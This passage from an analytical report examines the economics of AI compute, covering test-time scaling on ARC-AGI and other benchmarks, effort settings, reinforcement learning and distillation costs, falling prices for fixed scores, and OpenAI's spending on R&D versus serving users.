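In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, published results for a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 require the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles with 6 attempts at each, at a cost of $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 87.5%, at $4,560 per puzzle. People did such puzzles for about $5 each.

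The extra 11.8 percentage points took about 172 times as much compute. If a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis joins the two results, its equation is

score ≈ 75.7 + 5.3 × log₁₀(cost per task ÷ $26)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds 5.3 points, which gives the following steps:

| Cost per task | Score on the line | Added cost for the last 5.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| $26 | 75.7% | |
| $260 | 81.0% | $234 |
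| $2,600 | 86.2% | $2,340 |
| $26,000 | 91.5% | $23,400 |

These steps look the same size on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, but each costs ten times as much as the one before. On an ordinary dollar axis, the line would rise steeply at the far left and then be almost flat. Two measurements aren't enough to show that the real curve is straight on the logarithmic chart, and the last row lies well beyond the range ARC Prize tested. The score also can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten. On a separate public set of 400 tasks, the preview still failed about 9% at the high setting, including some that people find easy.

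ARC Prize has since repriced the runs, most recently at the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. A different token price shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. If tokens cost a tenth as much, a buyer could get the same score for a tenth of the money or, by the same equation, 5.3 more points for the same money, which is also the gain from a tenfold budget at the old price.

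OpenAI never sold the system that produced these scores. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low compute and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

### Effort settings on current models

Developers now sell models with settings for how much effort to put into a request, so customers can choose this trade-off. Anthropic's launch charts for Claude Fable 5.1 plot score against average cost per task on a logarithmic axis, according to the website claudefa.st. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tested the model at all five settings on an index that combines several tests. From the lowest setting to the highest, output rose from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score rose from 58 to 66.

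Eight points therefore took 11 times as many tokens, or about 35% more for each point on average. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest was close to that rate, raising the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76, for one more point. The scores are rounded, so the true gain from that step could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points. On another version of the index with a different scale, Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5.1's best score at the second-highest setting.

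Claude Opus 5's score curve on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work such as analysis and reports, flattens even on a logarithmic axis. The scores are Elo ratings, like those in chess, from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder reported the costs of the three highest settings.

| Effort setting | Elo rating | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1606 | $10.41 |
| Extra high | 1693 | $14.26 |
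| Maximum | 1720 | $17.79 |

The first increase costs $3.85 per task and adds 87 points, while the next costs $3.53 and adds 27. If points rose in proportion to the logarithm of cost, the second increase would have added about 61. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. Few customers would pay 25% more for that on routine work, though some might for an important report.

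Effort also affects models of the same family differently. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judged that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November release, was worth using only at high effort and was less efficient at medium and low. At its highest setting, it took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the newest version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Its score of 65 ranked first among comparable models. Because the index has changed, these figures can't be compared with Fable 5.1's $3.76.

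The most surprising curve comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported the model's results on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It ran the model with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between a game and the model. The standard harness carried forward only the notes that the model saved. The other used OpenAI's own features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

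| Effort setting | Standard harness: score and total cost | OpenAI features: score and total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, maximum effort scored more than three times as high as low effort and cost about a third less. A likely explanation is that thinking harder raises the cost of each move but may reduce the number of moves enough to make the whole game cost less. The scoring also rewards players for using few moves, so wasted moves raise the cost and lower the score.

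Changing the harness made more difference than changing the effort setting. At maximum effort, a different harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. An experiment that varies only the effort setting can therefore badly underestimate what a model could do for the same money.

According to the chart notes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a single model's scores typically approach a limit as thinking time increases. For the newest models, that limit is often the maximum score on the test. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Fable 5.2 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. All three scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, well above what the o3 preview had achieved with 1,024 attempts per task. When scores are already near perfect, a flat curve doesn't show how much the same compute would improve results on harder problems.

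### Substitute or complement

These results could mean that run-time spending substitutes for training, as the parity argument assumes, or that it complements training and only strongly trained models benefit much from it. In the second case, a developer that wanted more from long reasoning would have to spend more on both training and run time.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports the boldest results for substituting run-time computation for training. It found that, with search guided by a scoring model, a 1-billion-parameter model could beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a set of competition mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on that set and on AIME. The best search method depended heavily on the scoring model, which also needs training, so the small model's parameter count alone understates the cost of producing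 its answers. Mathematics problems with short, definite answers are also among the most favourable cases for search.

The prices that Brown and colleagues collected are closer to what a customer would consider. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. They also compared models from the same family and found that their coverage curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic axis but started at different places. Over the range where that holds, a better-trained model needs fewer attempts, by a fairly constant factor, to reach the same coverage.

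More attempts did not help in every case. Eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. On mathematics, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from solving 0.27% of problems with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be luck, because Brown and colleagues graded only the final answer, and 10,000 guesses can include a small number by chance. They also checked 105 solutions with correct final answers that a Llama model gave to easier problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90%.

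OpenAI's AIME results also favour the view that training and run-time spending are complements. The table uses OpenAI's published figures to show the effect of taking a vote among 64 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 points |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 points |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 points |

GPT-4o with 64 attempts did less than a third as well as o1-preview with one. An o1-preview attempt involves much more reasoning, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage for a given amount of compute. Even so, voting over the 64 attempts added little to GPT-4o's score, and the gains from voting tend to level off well before 1,000 attempts. ARC Prize similarly argued that no amount of extra compute would have got o3's results out of GPT-4. But on a narrow enough task, a great deal of search can make up for having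 almost no training. The same ARC Prize account notes that simple programs that tried many possible rules had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years earlier, while GPT-4o scored 5%.

Teaching a model to use extra compute at run time adds to the cost of training. Snell and colleagues found that prompting PaLM 2 to correct its own mistakes didn't work well enough, and they had to train it further both to revise and to score solutions. The benefit also varies by subject. Epoch AI expressed the gains from reasoning as the multiple of training compute that would have brought the same improvement. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that multiple was four times as high on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI expected almost no gain on some tasks.

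Training can reduce or increase spending at run time, depending on how often the model already succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Training that doubles the success rate cuts this to 11, so training substitutes for attempts. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs 2.3 million, which hardly anyone would pay for. Training that raises the rate to 1% cuts this to 230, which makes the attempts worth paying for and so increases spending at run time.

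Some recent models have needed less compute to match or beat earlier results, while another used more to score higher. Opus 5 at high effort outscored Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase at less than half the cost per task, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5 led a difficult coding test even at medium effort. But Fable 5.1 at its highest setting used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and scored four points more. Artificial Analysis found that it cost 20% more per task, despite a large price cut for rereading stored text.

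*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods, covering eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters and more than 30 billion generated tokens. No method was best everywhere, but for each type of model the best achievable score kept rising with the compute budget. Small models also benefit, on problems within their reach. The evidence suggests that training and run-time spending are substitutes for tasks that models can already do fairly often, especially when answers are easy to check, and complements for tasks at the edge of their ability. A developer whose customers keep needing the same work can use better training to reduce its running costs, while one that sells each new model for harder work should expect both costs to grow.

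## Training reports and prices: reinforcement learning, distillation and cheaper models

Much of what developers count as training now consists of running models. Some models generate thousands of attempts at a task and learn from them, while others write answers for smaller models to imitate. Developers do this partly to make models more capable or cheaper to run, which shifts cost from running to training. Their training reports show how fast the practice has grown, and price records show how much customers have gained.

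### Counting reinforcement learning

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem and learns from a grader's scores. In GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all the same, and the compute used to write those attempts doesn't improve the model.

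*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) splits the compute for this cycle into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Generating attempts is inference, and so is scoring if the grader is a model. By the formulas in the first section, generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N. If the model is trained once on every attempt and scoring takes little compute, generation accounts for only a quarter of the total.

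In reinforcement learning, writing attempts takes a much larger share of chip time than of FLOP. If chips run at 5% utilisation while writing attempts and 25% while updating the model, writing takes 63% of the chip-hours. That rises to 77% if the program discards half the attempts because they provide no training signal. Reinforcement learning is therefore mostly inference when measured in chip-hours or dollars, but often not when measured in FLOP.

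Epoch AI estimates that until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pre-training the open-weight model, 119,000 for adapting it to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, post-training cost $10,000 of the $5.6 million total.

DeepSeek then turned the same base model into R1, its reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning. This took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price, according to figures it published with the R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025. That is about 5% of the combined cost of this training and the base model's pre-training. More than two thirds of the chip-hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

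OpenAI's choice between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows why a developer might shift its spending this way. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but large models run slowly, so every experiment would have taken more time and compute. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to do this, so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead.

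Growth in reasoning training from such a low base adds little to the total cost at first. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the cost of pre-training, it would match pre-training after eight months, and the cost of the whole run would only have doubled. The next tenfold increase would multiply that total by 5.5.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. It said the model used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites a report that this was roughly as much as pre-training took, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Epoch AI estimates the whole run at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, though it warns that xAI's statements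 are often vague.

Half of that is 123 million chip-hours, which would yield 2–9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 23% utilisation. With chip time split equally, reinforcement learning probably accounted for well under half of the operations.

The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has built its recent models on ones that other companies trained. Digital Applied reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning. The other 15% was presumably Moonshot's original training of Kimi K2.5, which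 Cursor didn't pay for. Cursor says it is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

None of these figures shows the best share for reinforcement learning. Under the law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, that share should grow as budgets increase. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) contradicts this with a model in which the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, while pre-training keeps the largest share. Both results come from systems far smaller or simpler than commercial models, so they aren't enough to determine how a company like xAI should divide its chips.

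### How much an attempt teaches

Ord doubts that this spending can keep paying off. His argument, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much information a model receives in the two kinds of training. In pre-training, every token tells the model what actually came next. That gives it at most about 16 bits per token, and about 3 bits for most of the run, because much of the text is predictable by then. In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, it learns a single fact at the end of a long attempt. If p is the chance of success, that fact carries

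information per attempt = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than ordinary pre-training. An agent's task can take a million tokens, which makes the gap 100 times wider.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning. He adds that much of what pre-training teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He suspects that the shortage of information makes the gains from reinforcement learning narrower, so that models get much better at the tasks they practise but less often develop skills they weren't trained for.

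*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says its author once agreed with Ord, then explains why reinforcement learning still works so well, sometimes with strong gains after as few as ten updates. Each bit from reinforcement learning concerns success at the task, while most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal on every token, but the essay reports that this works less well than reinforcement learning, so the amount of information can't be what matters most. The essay gives no measurements for this comparison.

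The two accounts agree that reinforcement learning needs strong pre-training and can't replace it. Reinforcement learning can make small, precise changes to a model that already succeeds some of the time, but it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore first train the model on extra text about the target tasks, to raise its success rate to a useful level.

Ord's second argument rests on test scores. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. The estimate comes mainly from OpenAI's two charts for o1. A 100-fold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so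 the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude. Calculating from these scores without rounding the ratio of the slopes to a half gives a factor of about 4,300.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and plotted only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In small-scale experiments that Epoch AI cites, one newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as GRPO. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore less reliable for later reasoning models than for OpenAI's early ones.

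Ord and Epoch AI do agree that much of the gain comes from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Customers must pay for the extra tokens every time they want that gain. This kind of training therefore often raises the running cost per task, whereas overtraining lowers it.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation provides more information per solution than reinforcement learning does. A strong model, the teacher, writes its reasoning and answers for a set of problems. The developer usually keeps those that pass a check or another model's review, then trains a smaller model, the student, to predict them token by token. The student gets a training signal from every step of a solution, even if the teacher needed many attempts to find it.

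DeepSeek's R1 paper (2025) describes a large test of this. DeepSeek trained six open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples were reasoning problems with solutions by a late version of R1. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for R1, four of the six models, and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead.

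| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME score, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter student came within about ten points of R1 with 38% of the computation per token. The 32-billion-parameter student saves much less computation, because R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But the student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, so it can run on far cheaper machines. According to DeepSeek's published figures, creating the 800,000 examples took 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, each example cost about a cent.

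In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 examples. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when a program stopped it from ending its reasoning too early. Training on all 59,000 questions took 394 chip-hours and raised the score to 53.3%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 than the model trained on 1,000 examples got without the program.

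The $14 covers only the last step. Alibaba trained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $8 million at 25% utilisation. The $14 also excludes what Google spent on Gemini. A thousand examples seem to have been enough because the Qwen model already had most of the knowledge it needed and mainly had to learn to reason at length.

The same problem affects the accounts of larger models. DeepSeek-V3's post-training stayed at 5,000 chip-hours partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from the R1 series, whose cost is not included in the $5.6 million. In July 2026 OpenAI was openly using its large model Sol to post-train its small model Luna, according to Dawan Africa's *AI's two-player era ends as model prices collapse*. Luna's running cost is low, but its training cost is high if it includes Sol's work and appears low if it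 doesn't. Epoch AI raised the same accounting question about GPT-5 but did not settle it.

A teacher can also supply text for pre-training. Ord describes a reasoning model writing many proofs and programs, automatic checks testing them, and the best ones going into the next model's training data. Essays can't be checked this way, but a model could draft, edit and rate many versions, or sort human text by quality. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about 30 times as much text as GPT-4's pre-training used, so he thinks good text is scarcer than text in general. If he is right, using inference to produce synthetic data lets developers keep increasing pre-training, and both training and inference compute grow.

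Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in varied use. Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models are more brittle, and expects that below some size a model can't be a capable general agent, whatever model it was distilled from. AIME scores therefore overstate how much distillation saves in running costs.

### Distilling a competitor's model

A company can also distil a model that it doesn't own, by buying access and collecting the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this to its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax. Anthropic's statement gave over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

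If each of MiniMax's exchanges had contained 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million tokens, the output would have cost about $390,000, a tiny fraction of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined. The answers might have saved far more than that $390,000 in experiments and data. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit, since the s1 results came from 1,000 examples and millions of routine answers might barely improve a capable model.

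Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings in the companies' accounts. A company that learns from its rivals can skip many experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. But MiniMax also makes video models, and without them its share could be as low as 12.2%. The share at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was 12.3%. Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which could result from distillation or from training on web pages that contain Claude's answers. Denain and Wu consider this evidence inconclusive.

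Critics of the complaints replied that American developers had also trained on other people's work without asking. Ord mentions that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Distillation matters for the cost ratio because it can let one company benefit from research that another paid for, although the imitator still has to pay for chips to run its model.

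### Repeating distillation

Developers could also repeat distillation with one model as both teacher and student. In iterated distillation and amplification, the model first uses extra compute to produce better answers than it can give directly. It then learns to give those answers directly, and the improved model begins the next round. Ord explains the idea using AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which the company described in 2017.

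AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who was likely to win. It began with random parameters, so its first estimates were useless. Before each move, a search program called the network many times to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. After 25,000 games, the network was trained to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winners of the games. The next round of search then used the improved estimates.

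After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's count, its Elo rating levelled off at 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still reached 3,055.

After distillation, the network could therefore play at a professional level in a single pass, though search still added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Nearly all the training compute went to inference. For example, if the search calls the network 1,000 times per move and learning from that move takes as much computation as three calls, inference accounts for 99.7% of the total.

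For a language model, long reasoning would take the place of search. Single rounds of this process are common, as with DeepSeek's student models, and reports suggest that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to make training data for o3. But in October 2025 Ord had not seen any laboratory repeat the process successfully with language models. He thought it might level off quickly, need a larger model each round or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so each round can correct the mistakes of the one before. Most writing and office work has no such check, so a model could learn its own errors. If repeated rounds did work, a developer could spend heavily on inference during training and then sell a model that needed little of it.

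### The price of a fixed result

Few developers disclose what it costs them to run a model, so researchers track prices instead. Epoch AI takes a benchmark score that a well-known model achieved and tracks the price of the cheapest model that matches or beats it. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. Between those two points, the price fell about 27-fold per year. Epoch AI published a rate of about 40-fold per year, based on a line fitted through all the record-low prices. Across its benchmarks and score levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

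Prices per token overstate the savings if newer models need more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore used the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. With data from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted this equation:

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which accounts for each extra point being harder to gain near 100%. β₂ then gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. For models that offered a new combination of price and score, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but the data were too sparse to rule out a rise in prices.

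Gundlach and colleagues then separate the causes of the price decline. Competition between hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model close to its cost, so if prices fall faster for all models than for open-weight ones, they attribute the difference to shrinking margins. They divide the open-weight trend by the improvement in chips, which they take to be a 30% yearly fall in cost, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. The three factors multiply to give the total decline, apart from rounding.

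| Yearly fall in cost due to | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimate for algorithms is similar on both tests, and most of the difference between the tests is in the margins. The 90% confidence interval for algorithms on GPQA Diamond is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The hardware factor is also questionable. It is based on an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3, not 1.4. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. In a sample of all open-weight models, including those that were never the best value, costs at a fixed score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and may not have fallen at all.

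"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware and margins, including better data, mixtures of experts and distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that some of the savings came from spending more on training, through distillation and overtraining. Nobody has separated those savings from true gains in efficiency, so a 3-fold yearly fall in running costs doesn't show that the total cost of training and running a model fell 3-fold.

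Other savings come from running the same model more efficiently. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. This partly avoids the slow step of fetching all the large model's parameters for each token. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Later models suggest a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or roughly 5-fold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated the general trend at 5- to 10-fold a year.

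The hardware factor may have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips have evidently improved more at running agents than in their operation counts, though the comparison doesn't include their cost.

The price also depends on how fast the customer wants the answer. *Model Drop* (2026) lists Composer 2.5 at $2.50 per million output tokens and its fast version at $15. Faster service usually means smaller batches, which cost more per token. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider for each model partly for this reason.

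### Why the best result costs more

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. This cost can rise while the cost of reaching a fixed score falls, because each year's best model reaches a higher score. In the invented example below, the cost of any given score falls 5-fold a year, while each year's best model costs four times as much to run as the previous year's.

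| Year | Cost of the first record | Cost of the second | Cost of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | not yet possible | not yet possible |
| 2 | $20 | $400 | not yet possible |
| 3 | $4 | $80 | $1,600 |

In the third year, a customer who only needs the first score pays $4 instead of $100, while one who always wants the best score pays $1,600. The second customer also benefits from falling costs, since the third record would have cost $40,000 at first-year prices, but still spends more each year because the best scores take larger models and longer reasoning.

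The real increase is less certain than the fall in prices, because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark. Spending also matters more on some tasks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress among the best-value models disappears once the regression controls for the cost of each run. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, the record grew only 12% and 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on those two tests gained more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making each answer more expensive.

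Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how long high running costs last. Ord stresses that customers must pay for long reasoning on every use, and that a developer can't spread that cost over more customers as it can with training. Epoch AI replies that a task costing $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell 10-fold a year. Epoch AI is right about any fixed task, but people also change what they ask for when prices fall. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers took up a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month, according to the business school IMD.

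The rising cost of getting the best results probably makes training more expensive too. In reinforcement learning, the model must attempt hard tasks many times, so Gundlach and colleagues expect the cost of a training run to rise with the cost of a single attempt. If a developer trains its next model on day-long agent tasks, cheaper tokens may only slow the growth of its training and running costs.

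## What company accounts show

Outsiders can estimate the annual budget ratio, R&D compute divided by compute for serving users, for four developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and MiniMax and Z.ai in China. Wherever the two kinds of spending can be separated, the developer spent more on R&D than on serving users. But final training runs took only a small part of R&D spending, and OpenAI spent several times as much on serving users as on those runs.

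Company accounts seldom list compute for training and compute for running models separately. R&D expenses usually combine spending on chips with researchers' pay. Cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, may leave out the cost of serving people who use a product for free. Most of the work in calculating the ratio is finding out what each heading covers.

### OpenAI in 2024

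Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so these sums are what it paid cloud companies for computing that year, not the price of data centres.

The estimate comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent in 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure, which brought total R&D compute to $5 billion. Spreading the cost over three years would imply $6 billion and a ratio of 3.3, while counting only the $1 billion gives a ratio of 2.2. The documents' figures also included a forecast for the last quarter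 of the year. A later article, *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), cites a press report that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024. With that figure and $5 billion for R&D, the ratio is 2.1.

Epoch AI then estimated the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. They cost about $500 million in total, or 9.6% of R&D compute. Most of that was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million. (The $200 million for GPT-4.5 in the previous section was Epoch AI's round number for an illustration.)

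In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on R&D as on serving users, and nearly four times as much on serving users as on final training runs. Inference therefore cost more than training if training means only final runs, but less if it includes all R&D.

The gap between running and training costs was probably even wider for the models people were using in 2024. GPT-4.5 came out in 2025, so the 2024 bill for serving users didn't include it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, that would cost between $22 million and $112 million. If GPT-4o accounted for half of the $1.8 billion bill, OpenAI spent 8 to 40 times as much on running it that year as on its final training run.

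### OpenAI's audited accounts

Firmer figures appeared in June 2026, when the journalist Ed Zitron published totals from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He had seen the accounts, and the *Financial Times* had independently verified them. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgement on leaked numbers until OpenAI publishes its own. The table is in billions of dollars.

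| | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

According to TechSpot, the R&D figures probably reflect training and the cost of revenue probably reflects inference. On that reading, the ratio of training to inference costs was 2.9 in 2024 and 2.6 in 2025. Both ratios are probably too high as measures of compute, because R&D includes staff pay and the cost of revenue may not include all inference.

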